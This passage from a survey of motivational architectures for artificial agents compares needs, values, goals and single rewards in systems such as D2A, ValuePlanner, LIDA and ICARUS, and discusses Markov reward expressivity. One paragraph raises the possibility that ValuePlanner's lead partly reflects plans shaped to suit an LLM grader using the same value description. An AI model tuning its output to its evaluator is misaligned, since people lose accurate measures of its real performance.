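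Current models would probably be better than ChatGPT 3.5 at judging whether a need is satisfied. But a need cannot reliably correct a model's plans if the same model is too quick to judge that need satisfied.

### D2A: desires that propose the activity

In Humanoid Agents, needs could only amend a plan that already existed. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Simulating Human-like Daily Activities with Desire-driven Autonomy*, let them generate the activities. Their agent, D2A, receives no task and has eleven desires, which range from looking after itself to social contact and personal fulfilment. Each desire is a need with a level, and the agent repeats the same cycle all day:

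1. The levels of the desires fall at random as time passes.
2. The program describes the levels in words.
3. The model reads the description and proposes three activities.
4. It compares them and selects the one that seems to suit the desires best.
5. After the agent has acted, the model updates the levels according to what happened.

In the shared house, a hungry and rather lonely D2A agent might consider eating the rice alone, phoning a relative, or asking its friend to help cook. It could choose to cook with its friend because that serves both desires, which is also why Clarion's weighted vote favoured the shared kitchen. In Clarion, a modeller can see how much each drive contributed to the choice. D2A's language model compares the options in words, and the reasons it gives may not be the ones that determined its choice.

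*A Motivational Architecture for Conversational AGI* credits D2A with showing that an agent behaves better when its motives come from something more internal than a task prompt. But an agent that has information about its hunger should produce a more plausible day of activity than one that doesn't, whatever method it uses to choose its actions. A fair test of D2A's method must therefore give the methods it is compared with the same description of the agent's needs or values. The builders of ValuePlanner, a later agent, ran such a test.

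### ValuePlanner: lasting values and a classical planner

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Values and Behavior*, object that needs make an agent merely reactive. It eats when it is hungry and cleans when the room is dirty, but it has no basis for deciding which to do first, or for starting a long project when nothing is wrong. The first half of this objection is unfair to the architectures that rank or add up drives. The second has some force against D2A, although a drive for achievement or curiosity can also start a project. Their agent, ValuePlanner, which they presented in April 2026, has seven lasting values:

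- physiological security, which covers food, rest and comfort
- environmental security, a safe and predictable home
- hedonism
- stimulation
- achievement
- stewardship, or taking care of the home and what is in it
- enrichment, which means making something of ordinary activities, for example by tidying a room before relaxing in it

They adapted the list from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's ten basic values. They left out power, tradition and universalism because an agent that lives alone has little use for them. They also split security in two, merged benevolence with conformity to make stewardship, and added enrichment, which includes part of self-direction.

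A persona is a list of seven fixed weights, one for each value. The agent tries to maximise

value gain = sum over all steps and values of (weight × improvement in that value)

Suppose two agents in the shared house both give physiological security a weight of 0.5. One is a steward, with weights of 0.8 for stewardship and 0.2 for hedonism, and the other is a hedonist, with these two weights reversed. The improvements in this example are invented.

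| Plan | Physiological security | Stewardship | Hedonism | Gain for the steward | Gain for the hedonist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eat the rice and wash the bowl | 4 | 2 | 1 | 3.8 | 3.2 |
| Watch television | 0 | 0 | 5 | 1.0 | 4.0 |

ValuePlanner's weights do not change when the agent gets hungry. Hunger can affect the choice only through the improvement, if the model rates a meal as worth more to a hungry agent. In Keramati and Gutkin's theory, a formula guarantees this, whereas ValuePlanner depends on the model's estimate. The model apparently does account for the agent's state, since with the same "achiever" persona, a rested agent went straight to its projects and an exhausted one slept first.

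ValuePlanner divides the work between a language model and an older kind of program. One copy of the model, the generator, proposes a list of subgoals. A second copy, the critic, looks for a better trade-off between the values and for subgoals that could be merged. The generator then revises its list, and this can happen up to four times. Each subgoal must describe a lasting state of the world, such as a cup being full of water. The model can't use "the tap is on" as a subgoal, because that is only a means, or "the agent is in the kitchen", because that has no lasting effect.

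A classical planner called Fast Downward then searches for a sequence of actions that leads to this state. It follows explicit rules about what each action requires and changes, so it excludes actions that sound reasonable but are impossible, such as pouring water into a closed cupboard. Zhang and colleagues treat a failure to find a plan as proof that the subgoal is unreachable. That is too strong, because they stop the planner after 15 seconds and the rules may be incomplete. They acknowledge that the agent could never discover that a bowl also works as a lid.

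After each subgoal, the model reassesses the situation and may revise the remaining subgoals. For example, an agent already at the fridge can take out the milk it will need later.

Zhang and colleagues ran the agent in a simulated home with 94 objects. Their ten scenarios combine five personas with two starting conditions, such as rested and full or exhausted and hungry. They compared the agent with others, including ReAct, which alternates between reasoning and acting; Reflexion, which revises its behaviour after criticising its own mistakes; and Plan-and-Solve, which writes a complete plan before acting.

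| Agent | Value gain | Preference alignment | Different types of action |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 7.60 ± 3.03 | 0.81 ± 0.14 | 7.3 |
| Reflexion | 11.48 ± 5.09 | 0.76 ± 0.21 | 10.5 |
| Plan-and-Solve | 11.80 ± 5.69 | 0.79 ± 0.17 | 10.6 |
| D2A | 11.91 ± 4.88 | 0.75 ± 0.17 | 10.1 |
| ValuePlanner | 17.08 ± 7.15 | 0.80 ± 0.17 | 16.1 |

Preference alignment measures how well an evaluator can infer the persona from the agent's actions alone, where 1 is a perfect match. ValuePlanner gets more done than ReAct and does a greater variety of things, but its behaviour doesn't reflect its persona any better. This is disappointing for a system meant to turn values into behaviour, and its much larger value gain doesn't make up for it.

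The value gain is uncertain. The language model GPT-5, in its reasoning mode, scored the runs using much the same description of value that ValuePlanner's critic had used to improve plans over up to four rounds. Some of the lead may therefore come from plans that suit the scoring, although Zhang and colleagues found a strong correlation between the scores and 13 people's judgements of pairs of runs. The scores also vary widely. ValuePlanner leads D2A by 5.2 on average, but its own scores typically vary by 7.15. Part of that variation must come from differences between the scenarios, so comparing the agents scenario by scenario would be more informative.

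Tests of ValuePlanner's parts suggest that the critic matters most. The value gain was 12.42 with no rounds of criticism, hardly more than D2A's, and 14.61 with two. Revising the list after each subgoal did not raise the value gain. A version without this feedback reached 18.30, slightly more than the full system, though 5.13% of its attempts to act failed, compared with 2.97% for the full system. Zhang and colleagues argue that feedback makes the behaviour more coherent in ways that the value gain doesn't capture. That is possible, but it would make the value gain a poor measure of what they want.

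All the agents in this experiment received the same descriptions of the seven values. D2A scored higher than ReAct but about the same as Plan-and-Solve, which has no mechanism for needs. By this measure, once an agent has been told what to value, D2A's way of proposing and choosing activities apparently works little better than writing a plan in advance.

### Agents compared with and without the motivational part

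A cleaner way to measure what needs contribute is to remove them and leave the rest of the agent alone. Yan, Piao and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating Generative Social Agents via Theory-Informed Workflow Design*, did this with simulated city dwellers. For bodily needs such as hunger and fatigue, a formula in the style of Hull updates a number that grows as the need goes unmet:

new deficit = old deficit + natural increase − amount satisfied

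up to a maximum. Social needs and safety depend more on how a person sees things, so a language model reads about recent events and estimates their effect. A rejection, for example, might raise the need for company. The model then proposes activities that would serve an active need and scores each for how much the agent likes it, whether others would approve and how easy it is.

They compared the agents with records of how 159 people moved around Beijing over a week. The table gives the agents' errors, so lower is better. Act2Loc is a conventional program for generating realistic travel data.

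| Agent | Distance ranged | Places visited per day | Number of intentions per day | Order of intentions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With needs | 0.023 | 0.038 | 0.073 | 0.094 |
| Without needs | 0.371 | 0.433 | 0.171 | 0.392 |
| Act2Loc | 0.024 | 0.042 | 0.131 | 0.391 |

Removing the needs made the language-model agents much worse on every measure. But this test removed the whole motivation module at once, both the stored numbers and everything the model reads about needs, so it cannot separate their effects. Act2Loc is nearly as accurate as the full agent about where people go, so a program can get the movements right in other ways. The full agent is clearly more accurate only about what people intend to do and when.

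Bao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Embodied Multiple Behavior Control Systems for Human-like Agents*, provide a test that comes closer to doing so. Their agent, GEMS, has habits as well as goals. It draws on a collection of 571 everyday habits, each tied to a cue, and chooses between a habit and a step towards its goal by a formula:

goal weight = preference for goals × (1 − interference)

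score = goal weight × value for the goal + (1 − goal weight) × habit strength

Interference grows with stress, exhaustion and mental load. Suppose the agent is making dinner when its phone lights up. Chopping onions has a value of 0.9 for the goal and no habit strength, while checking the phone has a value of 0.2 and a habit strength of 0.6. If the preference for goals is 0.5 and there is no interference, chopping scores 0.45 and checking the phone scores 0.40, so the agent keeps chopping. An interference of 0.4 lowers the goal weight to 0.3. Chopping then scores 0.27 and checking the phone scores 0.48, so the agent checks the phone. Stress works like one of Psi's modulators.

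When Bao and colleagues started the agent in a worse psychological state, the share of habitual actions rose from 41% to 53%. When they removed interference from the formula, the share rose only from 36% to 37%, even though the description given to the model still included the psychological state. In this design, the shift toward habit came from the interference in the formula, as describing the stress was not enough to produce it.

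They also tested D2A again, along with ASVO, a system for groups of agents that Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Beyond Self-Interest*. According to the paper's project page, ASVO's agents have structured social desires, which they update by reflecting on their interactions, and a social value orientation, which is how much they care about others' outcomes as well as their own. GEMS averaged 88.21 out of 100, D2A 72.02 and ASVO 38.65 for naturalness, coherence and fit to personality, all scored by ChatGPT. This hardly tests the agents' desires, because the agents were given 30 goals, such as preparing dinner or cleaning the kitchen, and D2A's desires are meant to decide what the agent does. If ASVO was tested alone, as GEMS was, it also had no group to interact with.

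### A motivational state or a part to play?

D2A's desire levels persist from one step to the next, and they fall whether or not the model mentions them. But they can influence the agent's choices only after the program has turned them into text. *A Motivational Architecture for Conversational AGI* is therefore only half right when it criticises D2A's desires as "text-prompted rather than grounded in persistent need deficits".

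A sceptic could also argue that a model that reads "you are very hungry" only continues the text in a fitting way, as it would for any character in a story, and that nothing in the model is short of energy. *DeepThought* (2023) similarly argues that language models lack what a self-motivated agent needs, because they are essentially stateless and carry nothing over from one conversation to the next. *MotiveBench*, by Yong, Lian and colleagues, tests models with 600 questions about people's motives in 200 situations, but a model could answer all of them correctly without wanting anything itself.

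There is some evidence that a prompted motive sits on top of tendencies the model already has. *Port of Mars* is a game in which players trade resources and look after a system they all depend on. *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Human Behavioural Experiments* (2025) describes players that each received a social value orientation as an angle, which can be calculated from how someone divides money in a series of choices:

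angle = arctan((average given to the other − 50) / (average kept − 50))

Someone who keeps 100 and gives 50 has an angle of 0°, and someone who keeps and gives 85 has an angle of 45°. Players with selfish angles did far more often ask for more than they offered. But one proposed explanation for the results is that the models are cooperative by nature and the prompt cannot fully override this. Another is that the players always communicated, which also helps human groups to survive. *Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment* (2026) uses a method that could help to decide between these explanations. It calculates a model's angle from the probability the model gives to each option in the standard test, so researchers can check whether a prompt has changed the model's preferences outside the game.

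Defenders of prompted needs can reply that the agent is the whole system, made up of the stored need levels, the program that lowers them, the language model and the simulated body. The language model may want nothing by itself, but the same is true of Clarion's rule for choosing goals. D2A expresses a drive as a sentence, while Clarion feeds a number into a neural network, and it is hard to see why only the number should count as a drive.

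This reply seems right, but it covers only agents in which something persists. In *POSIM* (2026), a simulation of opinion on social media, a language model infers each user's motives anew at every step from the user's beliefs and what the user has just seen, and rates them from "very low" to "very high". The program keeps no other record that could make one of two users with the same beliefs lonelier than the other. *Unified Mind Model* (2025) omits humanlike motivation as too complex and keeps only a module that manages goals. ValuePlanner is a mixed case because its bodily levels change but its values do not.

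Keeping the levels outside the model also makes the dispute easier to test, because an experimenter can set a level that contradicts the story. Suppose a character has just finished a large dinner, but the program reports a fullness of 0. An agent that goes back to the fridge is following the level, while one that dismisses the report as a mistake and goes to bed is following the story. Humanoid Agents came close to this experiment by starting the day with one need at zero, and the result differed between needs. Under a rule like the one in GEMS, the level has an influence that the model's reasoning cannot override.

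Persistence also changes the later consequences of an action. In *Synthetic Linguistic Agency*, Chen and Chen (2026) built an agent whose health only declines and which dies when its health reaches zero. The agent can answer or refuse its partners' requests and ask for protection in different ways, and it learns which way of asking works with each partner. Chen and Chen then continued the lives of 400 trained agents under different rules. In one version, damage accumulated until death, and in another, the agent's health returned to its starting value after every round.

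Choosing the right form of words made protection about 30 percentage points more likely under both rules, and immediately saved the agent about 0.3 rounds of expected life. With the reset, none of this benefit reached the next round, which follows from the reset itself. Being close to death shifted the choices of agents with a lasting body by about 1.6 percentage points more than those of agents whose health was reset. This small difference is more informative, but it is also partly built in, because the agents with the reset were maximising a separate score that ignored their health.

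A statistical planner chooses this agent's actions, and a fixed routine puts them into words, so the experiment cannot show how a language model would respond to the same stakes. Other systems that Chen and Chen discuss come closer to testing this. In DECIDE-SIM, four language-model agents lose power every turn, can talk and share their remaining power, and shut down permanently at zero. Shutdown is a real loss for the agent, in the sense that nothing it does afterwards can count, but the language model behind it loses nothing and can play the next agent immediately.

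## What a separate layer of goals adds

ValuePlanner works towards explicit subgoals, whereas Tyrrell's simulated animal functioned without any. Since drives can select actions directly, a designer needs a reason to add goals between drives and actions.

Wiegman (2020), in *Emotional Actions Without Goals*, defines a goal strictly, as a single representation that determines both how an agent selects its behaviour and when the action has succeeded. A persistence bonus keeps an agent eating, but it is not a goal in this sense because it includes no description of what would count as having finished.

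### Which benefits need a goal

Simpler mechanisms can easily provide persistence. A bonus or mutual inhibition stops an agent from dithering between food and water without any record of what the agent is trying to do. Interruptions are harder to handle. Suppose the agent in the shared house is frying onions and has to go upstairs for ten minutes. Afterwards it is still hungry, but hunger alone could just as well lead it to eat biscuits instead. If it happens to pass the kitchen, seeing the pan may prompt it to resume cooking. A stored goal matters when there is no such cue and several actions would satisfy the same drive. Even then, the agent may need only a memory. Yoshida's foraging agent had no explicit goals and used its network's memory to keep track of where the food was.

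An agent can head for something out of sight without having a goal. A Q-learner will walk towards rice it cannot see once it has learned, over enough evenings, to assign the stairs a high value. O'Reilly, Hazy and colleagues argue in *Goal-Driven Cognition in the Brain* (2014) that goals make new plans easier to find, because reasoning backwards from a goal takes less computation than projecting every possible action forwards. With ten possible actions at each step, a forward search for a six-step plan has a million sequences to consider. If only two actions could bring about each condition that the meal requires, working backwards leaves 2⁶ = 64 sequences.

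This is a good argument for working backwards, but Maes's network does that too, by passing activation back from a drive. Such networks have more trouble when an agent has to tell many objects or places apart. *Pronomes in Behavior Nets* describes these problems and extensions that reduce them. For example, if three housemates own similar pans, a goal can specify the one the agent borrowed, while a module for washing "the pan" does not specify which one.

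Instructions are a stronger reason to give an agent explicit goals. An animal can learn to respond to a fixed set of commands as it would to any other stimulus, but nobody could train a separate response to every request a housemate might make, such as to take the bins out by seven unless the lorry has already been. To follow such a request, the agent has to build a description of the result, remember it while doing other things, and check it against the world. It still needs some drive to make it comply. A reinforcement learner with a goal-conditioned policy can follow instructions this way, but only because it takes a goal as input.

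One action can serve several drives without a goal, as in Tyrrell's free-flow hierarchy. A project is harder because its early steps may serve none of them. For example, an agent might be able to satisfy both its hunger and its wish for company by cooking for a friend, but first it has to walk to the shop in the rain. If it only added up its drives' preferences for the next action, it would probably stay at home. It would go if past dinners had given the walk a high learned value. So a goal helps mainly with projects the agent has not tried before.

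A goal also lets the agent explain its actions, for example when a housemate asks why it is going out. An agent without goals could report its drives, but "hunger 0.6, company 0.3" would fit almost anything it might do in a kitchen. "I'm buying onions" is more useful, provided that the goal actually controls the behaviour. A program could store that sentence for display and choose its actions another way. An experimenter can check by changing the stored goal and seeing whether the agent's behaviour changes.

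### From a motive to an intention

An agent that can hold goals must also decide which ones deserve attention. *A Proposal for a Study of Motive Processing* (Beaudoin and Sloman, 1991) starts from Simon's observation that people have many independent motives and a limited capacity to deal with them. Even considering a goal takes time that the current task may need, so an agent cannot examine every new goal to decide whether it deserves attention.

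Their solution is to give each goal an insistence, a quick and rough estimate of its importance and urgency. A filter lets a goal reach the agent's attention only if its insistence exceeds a threshold. The threshold rises when the agent is busy with something important and urgent, which supplies part of the rule that Simon's interrupt system lacked. The filter has to be fast, so it will sometimes make mistakes.

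Once a goal has passed the filter, the agent can assess it more carefully:

- Importance is how much the goal matters, either for itself or as a means to something else. A means to a very important end may matter little if other means would do as well.
- Terminal urgency is how little time remains before it is too late. At a quarter to five, someone who wants the five o'clock train has fifteen minutes.
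- Gradual urgency is how much worse the result gets with delay, as when a student loses 5 points for each day that a paper is late.
- Cost includes the time needed for planning and the other goals that the agent would have to give up.
- Opportunity is a situation that lowers the cost of a goal, or of several at once.

MicroPsi's formula for urgency covers only the terminal kind and assumes that urgency rises steadily towards a deadline. Beaudoin and Sloman point out that urgency can also fall and rise again. Planting seeds, for example, becomes urgent every spring.

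The assessment need not be complete, or even numerical. For example, a committee member can oppose a proposal because it is discriminatory, without scoring that objection. The agent may then adopt the goal as an intention, postpone it until some condition holds, or reject it. It can pause planning for an adopted goal and resume later, and it can drop the goal once it is achieved or no longer matters. A rejected goal may return and go through the whole process again.

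### Smoke while the onions are frying

Suppose the agent is cooking dinner for itself and its friend. The numbers here are invented.

| Event | Insistence | Threshold | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its phone buzzes while it is frying onions | 0.2 | 0.5 | It keeps stirring |
| It smells smoke from the hall | 0.6 | 0.5 | It considers the smoke |
| During the search, a housemate asks for help with a spilt drink | 0.6 | 0.7 | It keeps searching |

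The agent judges that a fire would be very important, that it may have only minutes, and that looking will delay dinner. It adopts the goal of finding the source and postpones cooking until it has explained the smoke. Before leaving, it turns off the hob, since an unattended pan could start a second fire. The search raises the agent's threshold for interruption to 0.7, so it ignores a request that would have interrupted the frying.

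The smoke turns out to be from burnt toast, so the agent drops the goal of finding its source. The condition for returning to dinner now holds, but the onions are cold and the friend will arrive in ten minutes. Beaudoin and Sloman note that the assumptions behind a suspended plan may have changed, so an agent has to decide whether to resume it. Here the agent keeps the goal of a shared dinner but abandons the suspended plan and makes omelettes.

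If the smoke had been fainter, with an insistence of 0.4, the filter would have blocked it and the agent would have continued frying. Lowering the threshold to 0.3 would let the smoke through, but also everything else rated between 0.3 and 0.5. The agent can't solve this by thinking harder about each signal, because the filter exists to spare it that work. For some dangers, Beaudoin and Sloman let a very intense signal bypass the normal process and interrupt planning at once, although the threshold for this also depends on what the agent is doing.

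Stored goals also need maintenance. If the friend cancels, an agent that adds up its drives' preferences at every step will leave her out of the next sum, but an agent with stored goals may go on cooking for two. Beaudoin and Sloman suggest an index that links motives to the actions that serve them, so the agent can find the actions that the cancelled dinner had justified. It can then skip the second plate and still make the omelette, which hunger justifies.

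They planned to test their account in a simulated nursery, which Beaudoin was still programming in 1991. Its nursemaid is a stationary machine that looks after robot babies. The babies can fall into ditches, run out of battery or injure one another when crowded. Simple robot nannies report problems and carry out the nursemaid's instructions.

In one scenario, the nursemaid has a baby moved out of a crowded area and starts planning what to do about another whose battery is low. It then infers that an older baby is missing. Older babies matter more to it, so this signal is intense and interrupts its planning. It asks every nanny for a view of its area and arranges to send out a search if the baby does not turn up. It then returns to the low battery and, while busy with that, overlooks a fourth baby whose battery is also running down, since a limited mind will miss some problems however well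 it ranks the ones it considers.

A goal can also be more insistent than is warranted. *Towards a Design-Based Analysis of Emotional Episodes* uses a design of this kind to interpret perturbance, a partial or total loss of control of attention. In the shared house, the agent might know that the smoke came from the toast and still be unable to stop thinking about fire. The quick estimate of insistence could stay high after the agent's considered judgement had changed. The paper offers this as a possible interpretation and does not claim that the human mind has the same architecture.

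### LIDA: feelings and a competition for attention

The LIDA architecture limits attention through a competition. *LIDA* (Franklin, Madl and colleagues, 2013) describes a cycle that the agent repeats about every 200 to 300 milliseconds. In each cycle, the agent interprets what it senses, and groups of processes called coalitions compete to bring their contents to attention. The architecture broadcasts the winner's contents to its other parts, where they recruit processes that could help with a response. It also includes a variant of Maes's network.

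In LIDA, feelings, including emotions, provide the motivation. According to Franklin and Ramamurthy, motivations prime actions, and emotions provide a common scale for the values that decide between motivations. In the kitchen, worry about the smoke could therefore be weighed against the pleasure of cooking, although one concerns safety and the other food.

A competition and a filter differ most when little is going on. A phone message that rates 0.2 never passes a filter with a threshold of 0.5, but it wins a competition if everything else rates 0.1. Under competition, a bored agent might therefore answer its phone even though the message matters no more than before.

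Some events are too urgent even for a fast cycle. *Artificial Motivation for Cognitive Software Agents* (McCall, Franklin and colleagues, 2020) describes a motivational system for LIDA that ranges from alarms through appraisal, attraction and aversion to deliberation and planning. An alarm that bypasses the competition for attention could make the agent pull its hand away from a flaring pan before it attended to the flame. The agent would use the slower mechanisms to find the source of a faint smell.

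The short cycle also makes it clearer why longer projects need some kind of stored aim. Because LIDA's cycles overlap, it can run five to ten per second, or 6,000 to 12,000 while the agent cooks for twenty minutes. If feelings decided each competition from scratch, the agent would have to favour dinner thousands of times. Franklin and colleagues allow for higher-level processes that extend over many cycles, but in 2013 neither these processes nor the use of feelings as motivators had been tested systematically.

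### ICARUS: rules that nominate goals

ICARUS already had explicit goals, but a programmer gave the agent a fixed set. In *Nomination and Prioritization of Goals in a Cognitive Architecture*, Choi added general rules that each pair a goal with the conditions under which it is relevant. On every cycle, the agent checks these conditions, nominates the goals that apply, and drops those that no longer do.

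For example, a simulated driver always has the goal of cruising in its lane, with a priority of 1. A car ahead adds the goal of getting clear of it, with a priority of 5, and a pedestrian adds the goal of stopping, with a priority of 10. If three people step into the road, the driver gets three separate goals, whereas the earlier version could attend to only one pedestrian at a time.

The priorities also depend on how well the conditions match:

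priority = default priority × degree of match

In Choi's other example, an ambulance driver has the goal of obeying traffic lights as long as there is no emergency, with a default priority of 2. While the ambulance waits at a red light, the emergency level rises to 8 out of 10. The condition "no emergency" now matches only to a degree of 0.2, so the priority of obeying the light falls to 2 × 0.2 = 0.4. This is lower than the priority of cruising, which is 1, so the ambulance drives through the red light. By a later junction, the emergency level has fallen to 3 and the priority of obeying the light has risen to 2 × 0.7 = 1.4, so the driver obeys the signals again.

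These rules make goals responsive but do little to make them persist. If a pedestrian walks behind a parked van and the driver no longer perceives anyone ahead, the goal of stopping may disappear when it is most needed. ICARUS keeps some information about a retracted goal in case the same one returns. Still, if the agent has to renominate a goal on every cycle, even an explicit goal behaves much like a drive that depends on what the agent can currently see.

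### O'Reilly: choose a goal, then hold it

O'Reilly and colleagues think that much of human thought starts with goals, and commitment to a goal is central to their theory. They propose that people find it unpleasant to have no active goal, and that they alternate between selecting a goal and pursuing it. While selecting a goal, people weigh costs and benefits cautiously. After committing to one, they care mostly about making progress, and they continue until they reach the goal or give up for lack of progress.

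A goal here links an outcome that matters to the agent, a way of perceiving how close that outcome is, and a plan of action. It need not be conscious, so the term is broader here than in Clarion, where goals are explicit.

O'Reilly and colleagues built a simulated rat that looks for meat, water, sugar or vegetables in a maze with four arms. In each run it has two needs, such as thirst and a lack of vitamins. These needs activate the outcomes that would satisfy them, which activate plans for reaching them. The vegetables taste bitter 80% of the time, and the rat has learned to expect this. The expectation suppresses the plan to approach them, so the rat chooses water even though the two outcomes are otherwise about equally attractive. It then keeps this goal, turns until it sees the landmark for water, and walks towards it.

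During the walk, the rat receives a signal for progress, which the model identifies with bursts of dopamine:

progress signal = sum over goals of (goal activation × change in estimated chance of success)

Suppose the agent in the shared house has committed to eating the rice. As it goes downstairs, its estimated chance of eating rises from 0.3 to 0.5. With an activation of 1, the eating goal adds 0.2 to the reward signal. The agent also passes its friend's open door, which raises its estimated chance of company from 0.2 to 0.7. If the company goal has an activation of only 0.1, it adds 0.05. The signal then mainly rewards the agent for continuing towards the kitchen, even though its chance of company rose more.

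An agent in O'Reilly and colleagues' theory behaves differently from one that always adopts the goal of its strongest drive, both before and after it commits to a goal. Before committing, a hungry agent is more likely to choose eating, but can still reject it if food is too hard to get. Afterwards, another drive can become stronger without replacing the goal. Clarion's fixed bonus for the current goal has a similar effect, but Clarion still compares goals in the same way, whereas O'Reilly and colleagues propose that commitment changes the comparison itself.

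The change might explain why people put off writing a paper and then find it less unpleasant than they expected. But people sometimes do the harder of two tasks first. O'Reilly, in *Unraveling the Mysteries of Motivation*, suggests that they do this to get rid of the dread. That is plausible, but a theory that can explain both behaviors needs a way to predict which will occur. O'Reilly proposes that the order may depend on whether the person sees the harder task as unavoidable, which an experimenter could vary.

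In 2014, O'Reilly and colleagues knew of no direct test of the two ways of valuing goals. They cite one suggestive experiment, in which monkeys had to complete one, two or three steps to earn a reward. The monkeys were faster and much more accurate on the second step of three than on the first step of two, although both steps were equally far from the reward. Already being committed might explain this. But a monkey starting a new task may also have just been rewarded for the previous one, which could slow it down.

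A later account of the theory, Computational Cognitive Neuroscience's *Rubicon*, gives two further arguments for commitment. The first is that agents learn more from failure after a full attempt, because a half-hearted one leaves it unclear whether the plan was bad or the agent hardly tried. The second is that small random departures from a plan add up. If an agent has a 5% chance of a wrong move at each step and one mistake ruins the plan, it completes a twenty-step plan only 36% of the time. But a reinforcement learner can avoid much of this by choosing less randomly once it has learned what works.

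An agent committed to a goal may miss a better opportunity or a danger such as a fire. Computational Cognitive Neuroscience therefore recommends the shortest goals that still lead to a measurable result, usually lasting seconds to minutes. The 2014 paper allowed goals lasting hours or even a few days. If a goal shrinks to a single action, the model appears to become ordinary reinforcement learning, as Computational Cognitive Neuroscience acknowledges. The theory's distinctive claim, then, is that holding a goal for even a few steps makes an agent more strategic over longer periods. The theory must also specify when a goal is complete. O'Reilly leaves open whether, for food, that happens at first sight, at first taste, or when the plate is empty.

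### Taking the goals away

None of these experiments removes the goals while leaving the rest of the agent unchanged. The simulated rat shows that a model can select a goal and hold it, but not whether it would do worse without one. Choi's comparison comes closer, but both versions of ICARUS have explicit goals and differ only in the rules for managing them. Choi also compares the versions by describing their behaviour, arguing that numerical measures would not be representative. In the ambulance example, the two programs behave much the same overall, although the new one is simpler and drives more smoothly. ValuePlanner's value gain did not fall when Zhang and colleagues stopped it from revising its subgoals, but it still had subgoals to follow.

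Removing an agent's goals also removes some of its memory, so a fair test would have to replace them with something else. It could compare two agents with the same drives, actions, training and amount of memory. One would reserve part of its memory for a goal, which it could change only when it succeeded, gave up or received an alarm, while the other could use all of its memory freely. The experimenter would interrupt both agents halfway through cooking a meal, when they couldn't see the kitchen, and later give them instructions that were not in their training. If the second agent returned to the right pan and followed the instructions as well as the first, a reserved place for goals would be unnecessary for those tasks. The experimenter would still have to check whether the second agent had learned to represent goals in its free memory.

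## Whether one reward can stand in for several drives

An agent with several drives has to trade them off whenever it acts, whether or not it has explicit goals. A designer who uses a single reward builds that trade-off into the reward. The reward can replace the drives only if it can express the same preferences, and it is a good replacement only if the agent learns as well from it as from separate drives. An agent that maximises reward may also keep seeking more indefinitely, whereas a need stops motivating action once it is satisfied.

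### Five conditions on preferences

Bowling treats a goal as a set of preferences between histories, where a history is the full sequence of the agent's observations and actions. Because results are often uncertain, the preferences also cover gambles between histories. The first four conditions in the table come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of rational choice.

| Condition | What it requires | A preference that breaks it |
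|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Of any two options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent | It cannot compare seeing a friend with finishing a painting |
| Transitivity | If it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C | It prefers rice to soup, soup to toast, and toast to rice |
| Independence | Mixing two options with the same third option, at the same odds, does not change which it prefers | It prefers an apple to a banana, but not if a coin toss may replace either with chocolate |
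| Continuity | Some gamble between the best and the worst of three options is exactly as good as the middle one | It accepts no chance of a fire, however small, for a hot dinner |
| Temporal γ-indifference | Putting the same step before two histories multiplies the strength of the preference between them by a factor from 0 to 1 that depends only on that step | Eggs for breakfast make it prefer fruit for dinner, and fruit for breakfast makes it prefer eggs |

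If preferences meet the first four conditions, every history has a value, and the reward for a step can simply be the rise in value that the step brings. But that rise may depend on everything that has happened so far, so somebody would have to remember the agent's whole life to calculate it. The last condition removes this problem. Preferences that meet all five, and only those, fit a Markov reward, which depends on the latest step alone:

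value of a history = reward for the first step + γ × value of the rest

### Eggs and fruit

*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) gives a proof that no Markov reward can express certain tasks. In one example, an agent moves between two states and must choose a different action in each, but it doesn't matter which action goes with which state.

The same structure appears when an agent needs both protein and vitamins. It has eggs or fruit at breakfast and again at dinner, and it should eat one of each per day, in either order. Suppose its state includes only the time of day. The designer then has four rewards to set, and might try these:

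| | Breakfast | Dinner |
|---|---|---|
| Eggs | 3 | 2 |
| Fruit | 2 | 3 |

Eggs followed by fruit earns 6, but fruit followed by eggs earns only 4, which is less than the 5 for eating the same food twice. Changing the numbers can't fix this. The two good diets together use each of the four rewards once, and so do the two bad diets, so both pairs have the same total and the good diets can't both beat both bad ones. Discounting doesn't help, because it shrinks both dinner rewards by the same factor.

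Adding the agent's protein and vitamin levels to the state solves the problem. Suppose each day starts with a deficit of 1 in both, each serving supplies one unit, and the reward is the amount by which the sum of the squared deficits falls. One serving of each food earns 1 + 1 = 2 in either order, while two servings of eggs earn 1 − 1 = 0.

A designer could avoid this by rewarding only eggs at breakfast and fruit at dinner, since a Markov reward can express that. But if the eggs ran out one morning and the agent had to eat fruit, this reward would still favour fruit at dinner, whereas an agent whose reward depends on its levels would look for protein.

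Abel and colleagues also measured how common such failures are by drawing 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each of many small worlds, most with four states and three actions. In nearly all of the worlds, rewards could express some of the sets but not all, and the share they could express fell as the policies in a set became less alike. Tasks that no reward can express are therefore not rare, although needs like hunger and thirst don't produce random sets of policies.

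Several rewards can express preferences that a single reward cannot. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) shows that for any set of deterministic policies, some collection of separate rewards can pick out that set. In the example, the designer could score protein and vitamins separately and accept any diet that gets at least 1 for each. Bowling replies that this extra power has a drawback, because the preferences it adds must break at least one of the five conditions.

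### Preferences that extra state does not repair

Minimum requirements, for instance, can break independence. Suppose an agent wants as much company as possible, provided that its average food balance isn't negative.

| Evening | Food balance | Company |
|---|---|---|
| Cook at home with a housemate | 0 | 1 |
| Go out with friends and skip dinner | −1 | 3 |
| Stay in alone and eat a double portion | 1 | 0 |

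The agent prefers cooking to going out, because going out breaks the food rule. Now suppose it tosses a coin and must stay in alone on heads. Its averages are 0.5 for food and 0.5 for company if it plans to cook on tails, and 0 for food and 1.5 for company if it plans to go out. Both plans satisfy the rule, so it now prefers to go out on tails.

If the agent tosses the coin only once, this preference is a mistake, because the double portion it would have eaten on heads can't feed it on tails. Over many evenings, double portions can make up for missed dinners, but then the agent's stored energy belongs in its state, and an ordinary reward can take account of it. Giving up independence therefore seems to gain little, at least for bodily needs.

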